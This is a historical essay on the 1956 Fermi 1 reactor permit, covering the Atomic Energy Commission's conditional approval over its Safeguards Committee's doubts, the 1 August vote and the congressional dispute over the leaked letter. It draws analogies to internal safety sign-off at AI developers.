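# The Fermi 1 Licence Dispute and Internal Safety Sign-off at AI Developers

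## How reactors were approved in 1956, and what a safety sign-off is

Fermi 1 was a nuclear power reactor on the western shore of Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. In August 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed a private company to start building it, although the AEC's own panel of outside experts had written that there was too little information to give assurance that it could operate safely at that site. Members of Congress protested, and labour unions sued. The Supreme Court settled the case in 1961, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted. AI developers now make similar decisions when they train or release a new model despite the doubts of their own safety staff. How similar these decisions are depends largely on what the law required of the AEC in 1956 and what power its reviewers had.

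### A commission with two jobs

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency created in 1946, spent most of its effort on weapons. In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker trace the change of policy to several pressures. Electricity companies wanted access to the technology, a presidential commission had warned that fossil fuels might run short as early as 1975, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first to offer nuclear power to countries that needed it. President Eisenhower signed a new law on 30 August 1954.

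The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and run reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect "the health and safety of the public". For research and development reactors, a class that included all the early power plants, Congress told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation needed to meet its safety obligations. The phrase "health and safety" recurs throughout the Act, but Mazuzan and Walker found little sign that legislators had discussed what it meant, and Congress left the AEC to set the standards.

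Some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the eighteen senators and representatives who oversaw the AEC, had considered giving the regulation and promotion of atomic power to separate agencies. But few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed to hire them and might have worked at cross-purposes. Inside the AEC, people mostly feared too much regulation. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, worried in early 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC's Division of Civilian Application, under a lawyer named Harold Price, both processed licence applications and helped companies that wanted to enter the business. When the hazards staff joined the division, it consisted of one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. A year later it had fourteen professionals.

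Five commissioners headed the agency. An early draft of the Act had named the chairman as "principal officer", and Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was on bad terms with Chairman Lewis Strauss, objected that this would allow a one-man commission. Congress agreed, and the final text gives every member, including the chairman, equal authority and one vote, with decisions made by a majority of those present. Strauss was a forceful chairman and a personal adviser to the president, but he could not issue a reactor permit alone.

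The new law did not bring a rush of investors, because nuclear electricity was sure to cost far more than coal power for years. In January 1955 the AEC therefore announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program. It offered to waive its fuel loan charges for seven years, do agreed research in its own laboratories free of charge, and pay a fixed sum towards further research. The companies had to pay for construction. Four groups sent proposals by the April deadline, and a selection board judged them on five criteria: likely contribution to competitive nuclear power, cost to the AEC, financial risk, the competence of the proposer, and assurances against abandoning the project. Safety was not a separate criterion, because the licensing review would deal with it. As regulator, the AEC would then have to judge projects it had already chosen to promote.

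### Leave to build, then leave to run

Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which allowed it to build the reactor but not to load fuel. Once the plant was built, the company updated its application, and the AEC had to find that the reactor would operate in compliance with the Act and the AEC's rules. If it made that finding, and nobody showed good cause to refuse the operating licence, the Act required the AEC to issue it. The outcome of the later court case depended on how much the AEC had to know about safety before issuing a construction permit.

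The AEC's own regulations loosened the first step further by letting it grant a conditional construction permit while technical information was still missing. The AEC needed only reasonable assurance that the company could build the plant without undue risk to the public and would supply the missing information later. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in early 1956 that the agency would probably have to issue conditional permits for all the demonstration reactors.

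There was a case for this approach. With so many designs under development, nobody could answer every safety question about a reactor before engineers had worked out its design in detail. The company got some assurance that it would have fuel and, eventually, a licence, and the open conditions gave it a reason to solve the remaining problems. A reactor without fuel cannot release radioactivity, so construction posed no nuclear risk to the public. Mazuzan and Walker nonetheless remark that the approach looked less than cautious for so dangerous a technology. Its weakness is that the company has spent its capital by the second step, so a refusal would cost it far more than at the start. Refusing is also much harder by then for the agency, whose other duty is to see reactors built.

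### The Safeguards Committee in 1956

The AEC had taken outside advice on reactor accidents since 1947, when it set up a committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety devices would prevent it. If the committee could then think of a worse accident that was plausible, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Teller thought a reactor failure could endanger a whole city, so the trials had to take place on paper. His friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In July 1953 the AEC merged it with a second panel, on reactor siting, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or Safeguards Committee.

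Its members were part-time consultants with other jobs. The chairman, Rogers McCullough, came from the Monsanto Chemical Company. In late summer 1956 he also became deputy director for hazards evaluation in Price's division, which troubled some of his committee colleagues. The work was growing fast. The full committee met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty times in the six years up to 1953.

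The AEC created the Safeguards Committee itself. The 1954 Act had a section establishing a General Advisory Committee on scientific matters, but none for the Safeguards Committee. It became a statutory body only in 1957, according to the foreword of *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator.

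To apply, the company submitted a hazards-summary report, which described the reactor and the site, listed the known dangers and estimated how much radioactive material an accident might release. Price's staff and the Safeguards Committee each reviewed it, usually after months of informal meetings with the company. The committee sent its advice to the general manager in a letter, and Price's staff wrote a recommendation. The commissioners received both documents and voted. The AEC treated the committee's letters as internal documents and did not routinely show them even to the Joint Committee. Its meetings on applications were closed. A member of the public could ask for a hearing, but had almost nothing to base the request on until after the AEC had issued the permit.

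The committee could not block anything. The commissioners had held from early on that they could not delegate the task of weighing safety against the needs of the programme. Mazuzan and Walker nevertheless describe the committee as highly influential on every question of reactor safety, and in 1955 the AEC's general counsel gave its strict criteria much of the credit for the agency's safety record. Its influence rested on custom and on the standing of its members.

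### A fast breeder at Lagoona Beach

The most ambitious of the four proposals came from Detroit. Walker Cisler, an engineer who became president of the Detroit Edison Company in December 1951, had pressed for years for private nuclear power. He organised forty-two utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms into a group to design a reactor, then formed the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) to build, own and operate it. He headed both. The AEC accepted the proposal in August 1955, and PRDC applied for a construction permit in January 1956. The plant was to produce a hundred megawatts of electricity on a nine-hundred-acre tract at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The nearby land was farmland, but Monroe, a city of twenty thousand, was about seven miles away. Detroit was twenty-nine miles to the north, and Toledo was thirty miles to the south.

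PRDC wanted to build a fast breeder. All reactors get their heat from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The new neutrons travel at about ten thousand miles per second. In the common type of reactor, water acts as a moderator, slowing them to about one mile per second, because slow neutrons cause fission more readily. A fast reactor has no moderator, so it needs fuel much richer in uranium-235, but it has more neutrons left over after sustaining the chain reaction.

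Each fission releases more than two neutrons on average, and the chain reaction needs only one. If an atom of uranium-238, the common form of uranium and a poor fuel, absorbs a spare neutron, it turns into plutonium, a good fuel. This process is called breeding. PRDC's designers surrounded a core of enriched uranium with a blanket of uranium-238 and expected the reactor to make at least as much fuel as it consumed. This appealed strongly because uranium seemed scarce at the time.

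Water would slow the neutrons, so the designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat very well and boils only at a high temperature, which lets the plant run hot at low pressure. But it can burn or explode on contact with air or water, and it becomes radioactive as it passes through the core. The designers put a second sodium loop between the radioactive sodium and the water that would drive the turbine, so that if a steam generator leaked, the water would touch only non-radioactive sodium.

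The most serious doubts were about how the core would behave as it got hotter. Reactivity is the margin by which a chain reaction exceeds or falls short of sustaining itself. At zero the power holds steady, and above zero it rises. The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity per degree of warming. A core with a negative coefficient slows its own reaction when it overheats, but if the coefficient is positive, heat speeds up the reaction, which makes more heat. Beyond a certain reactivity, called "prompt critical", the power climbs too fast for an operator to control. The Doppler coefficient covers the part of the temperature effect that comes from the thermal motion of the fuel atoms, and it too should be negative. Heat had already caused a partial meltdown in November 1955, when the fuel rods of a small experimental breeder in Idaho bent during a test and raised the reactivity.

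A meltdown can begin even after the operators have stopped the chain reaction, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. If the coolant does not carry that heat away, the fuel melts. In a fast breeder, the fuel is rich enough to sustain a chain reaction without a moderator, so molten fuel that runs together into a compact mass may also start a new and violent chain reaction. The last barrier is the containment, which in PRDC's design was a gastight steel building around the core and the radioactive sodium. Nobody had shown by experiment whether it would hold after such an accident.

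### Sign-off, override and veto

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a project is safe enough to go ahead. The AEC's vote on a permit was one example. Organisations can depart from a clean sign-off in several ways. An invented ferry company, whose chief engineer reviews each new ship, illustrates the differences.

| Term | Meaning | At the ferry company |
|---|---|---|
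| Override | A decision to go ahead after the appointed safety reviewers advised against it or said the evidence was insufficient | The engineer writes that she has no test results for the fire doors, and the director orders the ship to sail. |
| Bypass | A decision to go ahead without a safety review that the organisation's own rules required | The rules require an inspection, nobody makes one, and the ship sails. |
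| Compressed review | A review that the reviewers completed, but in less time than they said they needed | The engineer asks for ten days, gets three, and finishes in three. |
| Conditional approval | Leave to start now on the understanding that someone will answer the open safety questions before a later step | The engineer lets the yard build the ship, which may take passengers only after the fire doors pass a test. |

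After an override, there is a written objection to read only if the reviewers put theirs on paper, and after a bypass there is none because no one did a review. Compressed reviews are the hardest to judge for outsiders, who can't tell whether the reviewers found everything that mattered in three days.

The categories can also overlap. A conditional approval is an override too if the reviewers advised against even the first step, but not if they objected only to the later one. Much of the argument over Fermi 1 is about this distinction, because the experts had written about whether PRDC could safely *operate* the reactor, while the AEC was voting on whether PRDC could *build* it. A finding that "we cannot yet tell that this is safe" is different from a finding that "this is unsafe", and it counts as an objection only where the project's backers have to prove safety.

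Reviewers also differ in what they can do with a finding. Some can only advise, and the person in charge can decide otherwise. Others must sign before the rules allow a project to proceed, although a superior can often overrule them or change the rule. A veto is stronger because nobody else in the organisation can reverse it. In 1956 the Safeguards Committee could only advise. Approval required a majority vote of the commissioners, and no safety reviewer had a veto.

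At an AI company, a training run is the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it acquires its abilities. Internal use begins when the company's own staff put the model to work, for instance to write software or do further research. Release gives outsiders access, either through a product or by publishing the model itself for anyone to download. The safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and designs protections against them. A safety framework is the developer's published rules on which tests and protections a model needs before further training, internal use or release. Training corresponds only loosely to building a reactor, and release to operating one, because a reactor without fuel can do no nuclear harm, whereas a trained model already works and the company's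 staff may be using it long before anyone decides on a release.

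## The review panel's letter and the Commission's vote, 1955 to August 1956

PRDC asked for the reviewers' opinion long before it had an application to file. Its engineers had been in informal contact with the AEC's Division of Reactor Development since late 1954, and in March 1955 they began meeting members of the Safeguards Committee. The committee had given the project to a subcommittee of three, led by Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor of engineering and applied physics. The other members were Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation. Mazuzan and Walker, who worked from the AEC's internal minutes and letters, give the fullest account of what followed.

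### The first reviews

The subcommittee was fairly encouraging after two meetings, the second in Detroit on 20 April 1955. It approved Lagoona Beach as a site and did not ask PRDC to build and run a prototype somewhere remote first, but it strongly urged both the company and the AEC to do more testing.

The full committee met on 30 June 1955 and was more cautious. Members did not object to the site's water, weather or earthquake record. But PRDC's safety case consisted of calculations that nobody had confirmed by experiment, and members wanted the experiments done before they could recommend operating such a reactor so near a populated area. They were also worried about the plant's size, and asked what would happen if someone loaded too much fuel into the core and whether the reactor would stay stable as plutonium built up inside it.

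According to Mazuzan and Walker, the committee's members insisted on much more work before they would consider formally approving construction. The committee later described its position more mildly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), a letter about the finished plant, says the committee told the AEC's general manager on 29 July 1955 that the site was suitable for a contained power reactor, but that assurance of safe operation would require certain safeguards and new technology. The two descriptions differ on whether the committee had doubts about building the reactor or only about running it, which became important a year later.

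### The meltdown at EBR-I

Much of the missing evidence had to come from the AEC's experiments. Since late 1951 the Argonne National Laboratory had run a small breeder, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), at the AEC's test station in Idaho. It was the first reactor to produce electricity, and it had shown that breeding was technically feasible. In 1954 the AEC approved a larger successor, EBR-II. It was to produce 15 megawatts of electricity and use pumps, valves and heat exchangers like those of a full-sized power station. But Argonne would not start building EBR-II until 1956 or running it until 1959, and PRDC hoped to start its own reactor, several times larger, in 1959 or 1960.

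Tests on EBR-I in 1954 and 1955 gave discouraging results. They showed a positive temperature coefficient under certain conditions, and calculations from the tests pointed to some positive Doppler effects as well. To investigate further, the Argonne scientists started the reactor at low power on 29 November 1955 and raised the power slowly while drastically cutting the flow of coolant. They knew that the core might melt. If the temperature reached a dangerous level, they planned to "scram" the reactor, or stop the chain reaction at once.

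When that moment came, the operator and the chief scientist misunderstood each other. The operator began to lower the control rods by motor, although a much faster control was available to reduce the reactivity. The scientist noticed and hit the fast control himself. The incident took less than two seconds, and part of the core melted.

Later analysis of the data suggested that bending fuel rods were the cause. This was partly good news for PRDC, because designers can do something about rods that bend, whereas a problem in the physics of fast neutrons might have affected every large breeder. But in June 1956 the Safeguards Committee still did not think anyone had clearly established the source of the unstable coefficient. The people running the test had foreseen a meltdown and prepared for one, but they still lost part of the core because of a misunderstood order.

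### What PRDC could show in spring 1956

PRDC's engineers worked the Idaho data into their design, and in January 1956 the company applied for its construction permit with hundreds of pages of documents. The subcommittee met the engineers several times over the next two months. The 20 March meeting in Detroit shows fairly well how much anyone knew.

David Okrent, Argonne's expert on fast reactors, explained how the EBR-I results applied to PRDC's design and said that more experiments were coming. The conversation then moved to imaginary accidents. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the designers, had looked at British calculations of a meltdown after a loss of sodium. He thought the British had made unrealistic assumptions about the energy release, and that a containment building might hold such an accident. Wayne Jens, a physicist on the PRDC team, had been studying three cases:

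- The sodium boils out of the core, and the surrounding blanket squeezes the core together. Jens calculated an energy release equal to five tons of TNT.
- A substance containing hydrogen gets into the core and makes the reactivity climb quickly. He had not yet calculated the energy.
- Part of the fuel melts, falls to the bottom of the reactor, melts a hole there and forms a critical mass, and the rest of the core then drops on top of it. He had no figure for this one either.

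Without those figures nobody could say how strong the steel building had to be, and the subcommittee members agreed they could not make an informed judgment of the reactor until someone had studied such accidents further. Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, was estimating how much radiation people living nearby might receive after a leak, but his conclusions were still tentative. Walter McCarthy, PRDC's head of nuclear engineering, presented new estimates of the temperature coefficients. Both sides thought solutions to the temperature coefficient problems looked feasible but would take much more experimental work to find.

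Walker Cisler, PRDC's president, and his designers pressed for the permit without waiting because they believed they could clear up the uncertainties during construction, before they needed an operating licence.

### The letter of 6 June 1956

The full Safeguards Committee met on 3 June 1956 at Argonne's Chicago office. Cisler, McCarthy, Bethe and the designers' technical director, Alfred Amorosi, presented the company's data, and the members then discussed it among themselves. Rogers McCullough, the chairman, turned the discussion into a single recommendation to Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, dated 6 June.

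The committee first noted that PRDC's reactor went further beyond existing practice than any other of comparable power that an industrial group had proposed. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that it was unsafe for Lagoona Beach, but there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could operate there "without public hazard". Together, these two statements mean that the experts could not yet tell whether the reactor would be safe there. Quoting only one of them can make the panel sound either satisfied or firmly opposed.

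The committee also doubted that there would be enough experimental results by the time PRDC planned to apply for its operating licence, unless the AEC expanded its fast-reactor research. Even with more research, the members found it "impossible to say" whether the data would be ready in time.

The committee wanted "a clear demonstration" that a positive temperature coefficient as large as the one in EBR-I could not exist in PRDC's design. It asked for tests with a new EBR-I core whose rods could not bow, simulator studies, and oscillator experiments, in which operators vary the reactivity slightly in a regular rhythm and measure how the power responds. The results had to show that the coefficient was negative, took effect promptly, and was large enough to stop the fuel from melting. The committee also wanted PRDC to raise the power gradually once the plant was complete and collect more data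 before running at full output.

The committee next considered what would happen if the fuel melted anyway. It had not seen enough evidence that the containment would survive a credible accident in which the melted core became supercritical, with a growing chain reaction. It proposed experiments with mechanical mock-ups on how a core deforms when it melts suddenly. It also wanted design studies, again with mock-ups, to make sure that falling pieces of the core could not form a new critical mass. This was essentially the third of Jens's accidents, for which the company had no energy figure in March.

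The committee's last demand was the most awkward for the AEC because it concerned the agency's own programme. The committee insisted that the AEC give more emphasis to EBR-II, the only project under way that could provide engineering and operating experience with a similar fast reactor before PRDC's start date. If the containment research proved impossible or its results were not reassuring, it said, the AEC should convert EBR-II into a genuine prototype of the PRDC reactor. The members wrote that operating experience with fast reactors so far was "not wholly reassuring".

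McCullough ended the letter by commending PRDC for its willingness to risk its capital and prestige, and by warning it against steps so bold "as to risk the health and safety of the public". In the parts of the letter that Mazuzan and Walker quote or summarise, the committee makes no recommendation on whether the AEC should grant or refuse the construction permit.

### How far the members agreed

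The letter shocked PRDC, and it shocked AEC officials even more because the committee had found serious fault with their research. Harold Price, whose Division of Civilian Application had to write the staff recommendation, called a meeting with the subcommittee on 21 June to find out the reasons for the letter.

Brooks told him that the letter was a compromise. All the members had agreed to it, but it leaned towards the more cautious majority, which included Benedict. Brooks counted himself among a smaller, more optimistic group. The members had really differed only over the phrase "impossible to say". Brooks was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would give the assurance the committee wanted, while some of his colleagues put their confidence as low as 50%. These were personal estimates, not derived from a model of the reactor. They are still informative, because the members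 had the same data and had all agreed to the same conclusion, and Price could not have guessed from the letter how much their confidence varied.

A few days later Brooks explained further in a letter to Price. He thought a vigorous AEC research programme could settle the temperature coefficient well enough for PRDC to run low-power oscillator experiments on the finished reactor in Michigan. But he saw little prospect that experiment or theory would convince every committee member that the meltdown hazard was acceptably low. They would first want operating experience with a reactor much more like PRDC's than EBR-I was, and he too wanted to see results from EBR-II before the committee decided on an operating licence. Some members favoured a prototype at a remote site whatever the experimental results.

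Brooks wrote that he did not know whether the AEC should issue the construction permit. He thought the committee ought to take the most conservative position on any danger to the public. The commissioners, knowing the risks, would then have "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept", considering the national importance of the programme. This division of labour spares the reviewers from weighing safety against progress, but it works only if the commissioners settle on a level of risk. In Mazuzan and Walker's account of the meeting at which the commissioners voted, nobody put a figure on the chance of an accident.

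After reading the minutes of the 21 June meeting, Brooks felt he had left something out and wrote again, this time to the committee's executive secretary, Joshua Holland. He was confident that the research would answer the questions about the temperature coefficient and meltdown, but less confident about the programme as a whole, because those were only the questions people had thought to ask. He argued that designers working with such a new technology always meet surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that may still seriously affect safety. Separate experiments could deal with the known problems one at a time, but the main purpose of a prototype was to reveal the unknown ones where they would do less harm. Brooks considered the lack of a prototype the one serious safety argument against licensing PRDC, though he admitted that it was probably unfair to single out this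 reactor, since the same could be said of every industrial project.

That admission weakens the argument as a reason to stop PRDC in particular. If every new design needed a prototype at a remote site, the AEC would have had to rethink its whole demonstration programme. PRDC was still a more extreme case than the others. The N.Z. Press Association's *Private Atom Power Stations In U.S* reported that on 4 May 1956 the AEC had approved two large private power stations, one planned by Consolidated Edison about 24 miles north of New York City and the other by Commonwealth Edison about 50 miles south-west of Chicago. Neither permit caused an uproar. Both plants were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and the AEC's experts had more experience with these and more confidence in them.

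### A date for the ceremony

More than a month before the Safeguards Committee's June meeting, PRDC chose 8 August 1956 for its groundbreaking ceremony. Cisler told several officials the date, including Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman. He assumed that he would have the permit by then. In mid-June, after the committee had sent its letter, he mailed the invitations, including one to President Eisenhower.

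Strauss made the groundbreaking date public on 28 June, before a House appropriations subcommittee. Congress was debating the Gore-Holifield bill, under which the government would have built its own power reactors, and Strauss opposed it, arguing that private industry would do the job better. Clarence Cannon, a Democrat who supported public power, told him that companies such as PRDC were negotiating at length with no real intention of building. Strauss replied that PRDC had already spent eight million dollars of its own money and would break ground on 8 August. "I have been invited to attend the ceremony; I intend to do so," he added. His agency had not yet decided whether to allow the construction. Mazuzan and Walker think he let the remark slip in his eagerness to impress the subcommittee. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the conclusions of the Safeguards Committee's letter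 into the record of the same hearings, which set off the dispute with Congress.

According to the minutes in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1216* (1956), members of the Joint Committee asked Strauss in closed hearings on 26 and 27 June whether Cisler had a conflict of interest because he both ran PRDC and advised the ICA, the government's foreign-aid agency. Strauss told his fellow commissioners on 13 July that he saw no conflict, but he asked the staff to find out whether Cisler was also an AEC consultant.

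### The staff's answer to the panel

Price's staff were more optimistic than the committee, and they knew they would have to reconcile the two views to recommend approval. PRDC helped them on 11 July by amending its application. The company acknowledged its responsibility to the public for the safety of the design and operation, outlined its planned experiments, and submitted a report on containment.

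The commissioners met the same day, without Murray, to discuss whether to show Congress the letter. Willard Libby worried about the trouble they would have if they ever had to take a decision "contrary to the advice of our advisory committee". Price thought they might not have to. He explained that the staff and the committee usually argued back and forth and revised the conditions until both were satisfied.

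The staff paper that went to the commissioners took up the committee's points in turn. The staff agreed that there was too little information to give assurance of safe operation, and reported that PRDC agreed too, but they saw enough reason to believe that the problems could be solved. They accepted that the AEC should speed up its fast-reactor research. They also conceded that the answers might take longer than PRDC's schedule allowed, but expected to have them in time. The staff and the committee had the same facts on these points and differed mainly in temperament.

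The staff and the panel differed more over containment. The staff agreed that more research was needed, and were more pessimistic than the panel in one respect. They doubted that any studies would rule out a meltdown altogether, or that any design could remove all chance of melted fuel collecting into a second critical mass. Yet they concluded from the work already done that the building could contain the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that the analysts considered realistic. The panel had said in June that the evidence for this was insufficient. PRDC had since filed its new containment report, but the staff's conclusion still depended on which accidents counted as credible, and Jens's work in March had shown that this was far from settled.

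Brooks had repeated his argument about surprises to Price on 17 July. The staff replied that gaps in knowledge would certainly appear as the work went on, but that these had a "negligible probability of making the reactor unsafe with containment". They were therefore relying on the steel building to protect against unknown problems, and the panel had questioned the case for relying on it. Brooks had asked for a prototype because no one can list surprises in advance, and it is hard to see how the staff could have estimated their probability.

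The staff could do little to settle these questions themselves, because Price's division did no research of its own and relied on the company, the committee and the AEC's reactor developers for most of its information. The staff admitted that PRDC's plant would be a scale-up from EBR-I "of unprecedented magnitude". But PRDC now planned many of the tests the committee had recommended, including work on the EBR-I core, simulator and oscillator experiments, further measurements of the Doppler effect, and theoretical studies of meltdown. The staff expected this work and an expanded AEC programme using EBR-II to answer the safety questions, and they recommended the permit.

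### The vote of 1 August

Four of the five commissioners decided the matter on the afternoon of 1 August 1956. The fifth, the mathematician John von Neumann, had been ill since the previous summer and took little part in the Commission's work that year; he died in February 1957.

Price, who presented the case, said that everyone who had worked on it agreed about what the known safety problems were but disagreed about how likely PRDC and the AEC were to solve them. He proposed issuing a construction permit on the condition that PRDC resolve the problems before it received an operating licence.

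Murray asked McCullough, who was there to speak for the Safeguards Committee, whether its views had changed since 6 June. McCullough said they had not. "I am opposed to the issuance of this construction permit at this time," Murray said. He did not oppose the project itself. In June he had called the fast breeder an important part of the AEC's programme and had asked Congress for more research money to solve the problems. He was also the only commissioner who supported the Gore-Holifield bill, and he often clashed with Strauss, so the safety letter may not have been his only reason for opposing the permit.

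Harold Vance, a former car-industry executive, made the fullest case for approval. He admitted that the AEC was doing something "that we ordinarily would not do", since it normally issued a construction permit only when satisfied that the project met reasonable safety requirements. Getting that assurance might take some time, he said, and waiting could delay a very important programme. He said the commissioners thought the chances of solving all the problems were very good and would not have issued the permit otherwise. Strauss and Libby agreed with him.

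Vance also wanted the word "conditional" in both the permit and the press release. The permit was already conditional under the AEC's regulations, so the word added no protection. He wanted it because newspapers and members of Congress were already asking whether the plant would be safe, and he thought the Commission should make it as clear as possible that PRDC would not operate the reactor until the commissioners were satisfied. The AEC's formal wording of the condition appears in the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 1960 opinion in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, AFL-CIO v. United States*, the case that the unions later brought. PRDC had to submit a complete, final hazards report, and the Commission then had to find that the final design gave reasonable assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public.

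This changed the test for approving construction. In July, while discussing how to answer a senator's request for the committee's letter, the Atomic Energy Commission had considered saying that it would approve construction only once it was satisfied that the reactor's safety could be proved before operation. Under that standard, the commissioners could approve construction without yet believing that the design was safe, as long as they believed that someone would be able to show that it was. The panel members' estimates on that question had ranged from 50% to 95%.

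Strauss polled the commissioners, and the permit passed by three votes to one. Murray asked for the press release to mention that the vote was not unanimous. The other three refused, and Vance explained that the AEC should not get into the habit of announcing split votes in its publicity. The Commission had been more willing to show its divisions a few weeks earlier. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission record that on 13 July, with Vance present, it approved footnotes to its half-yearly report to Congress stating that Murray did not subscribe to the sections on reactor development, the civilian power programme and radioactive fallout. The report's covering letter is dated 31 July, the day before the vote (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). Congress could therefore read that Murray disagreed with the reactor programme in general, but the press release did not mention his vote against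 this reactor.

The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, four days before the ceremony.

### Did the chairman overrule the panel?

Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, attributed the outcome to Strauss, who he said had "decided to make good on his testimony". Later summaries have often simplified the affair in a similar way, describing a chairman who overruled his experts.

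The timing does count against Strauss. When he told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking, the panel's letter was three weeks old, and PRDC had not yet amended its application to deal with it. He spoke as though the permit were a formality, and he tied his own reputation to a date. Staff who reported to him would have had a good idea of the answer he wanted. But Mazuzan and Walker report no instruction from Strauss to Price's division, whose staff had their own reasons for optimism.

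Strauss could not have issued the permit by himself. If he had been absent on 1 August, Vance and Libby would still have outvoted Murray two to one. If any one of the three had sided with Murray, the vote would have been tied and the permit would have failed. Vance, rather than Strauss, supplied most of the reasoning.

It is less clear whether the panel was overruled, and its chairman, McCullough, thought it was not. A week after the vote, he wrote to his colleagues that his exchange with Murray had not been clear-cut. He said he could not have announced a change in a unanimous opinion without consulting them, and that he personally had no changes to offer on the points in the letter. But he thought the AEC now clearly intended to tie its fast-reactor research to the PRDC project, as the committee had urged, so "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee". He hoped the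 members would agree.

McCullough had written the letter, so he was well placed to know what it meant, but he was not a wholly detached witness because he had just taken a post in Price's division or was about to. His explanation also reveals a flaw in the procedure, because if he had not consulted the committee, the committee as a body had not judged PRDC's amended programme when the commissioners voted. The back-and-forth Price had described on 11 July was supposed to continue until both sides were satisfied, but it had stopped after only one side had given its answer.

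The wording of the letter mostly supports McCullough. The committee had called the information insufficient for operating the reactor, and the Commission did not allow PRDC to operate it. Brooks, who knew the members' opinions as well as anyone, had declined to say whether the AEC should permit construction. The members who wanted a prototype built at a remote site first had more reason to feel overruled, but the letter did not make this a condition for construction. In 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still called its statements from 1955 and 1956 "reservations".

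On this evidence, the decision was an unusual conditional approval, but calling it an override of the panel goes too far. Vance said openly that the AEC was relaxing its usual standard for a construction permit, and it did so for the design the panel considered the greatest leap. On containment, the commissioners accepted their staff's conclusion over the panel's finding that nobody had yet shown the building would hold. McCullough called the outcome only "temporarily a happy solution" and reminded his colleagues that the AEC and PRDC still had to produce the experimental data.

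## The leaked letter, Congress and the 1957 law

Congress learned of the Safeguards Committee's letter on 29 June 1956, a month before the AEC voted on PRDC's permit. Commissioner Thomas Murray read the committee's conclusions aloud, on the record, to a House appropriations subcommittee, so "leak" is a loose word for what happened. He had not warned the three other active commissioners, who were in the room.

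### Murray's reasons

Murray said he was trying to secure research funding. The AEC had asked for 55 million dollars for research and development on civilian power, and the subcommittee had cut this to 15 million. Murray argued that only more research could solve the problems of PRDC's reactor, and he used the letter to show what they were. This was a fair use of the letter, since the committee had itself asked the AEC to expand its fast-reactor work.

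The same day he told Senator Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee. According to Anderson's memoirs, which Mazuzan and Walker quote, Murray believed that the AEC "intended to ignore the signs of danger and grant the construction permit anyway". Anderson had a long-standing personal feud with Strauss and is not a neutral witness, but Murray's later conduct fits his account. Murray voted against the permit in August. In October, after Rogers McCullough told him that the Safeguards Committee's position had not changed, he voted to suspend it.

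Mazuzan and Walker think Murray's hostility to Strauss probably also played a part. The fight over public and private power may have contributed too. If a private company could not show its reactor was safe without years of government research, that was an argument for the Gore-Holifield bill and its government-built prototypes, which Murray supported. The House sent the bill back to committee in late July by 203 votes to 191, and the Democrats who had backed it were not inclined to be lenient with the AEC.

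Mixed motives among the opponents made it easy for Strauss to treat the safety question as politics. At the groundbreaking in August he called the opposition part of "the attack on the free enterprise development of nuclear power". But Anderson and Representative Chet Holifield wanted the country to build more reactors, and Murray did not object to the project itself.

### "Administratively confidential"

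The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". The committee's members were angry that the AEC had told them nothing about the letter, and that Murray had taken it to an appropriations subcommittee first. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, immediately telephoned to ask for a copy. The AEC's staff discussed his request but did not act on it until Anderson demanded the letter in writing on 9 July.

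Four days later the AEC sent it and asked the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", which would keep it out of the public record. Ramey returned it the same day because Anderson would not accept it on those terms. Anderson then asked again for a copy without conditions, citing "an overriding public interest" in letting Congress, state and local governments and people near reactor sites know the facts about the hazards. The commissioners replied that the Joint Committee was free to refuse the request for confidentiality, and offered to discuss the principle in a closed session. The Joint Committee did not answer.

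Senator Anderson told the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, the substance of the letter on 16 July, and Williams asked the AEC for a copy. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, refused and instead offered a meeting and the public parts of PRDC's application. The state where the reactor would be built therefore had to rely on Anderson's summary of the experts' doubts. Those doubts did not turn Williams against the project. Later in August he accepted his own study committee's view that the permit's conditions adequately protected the public.

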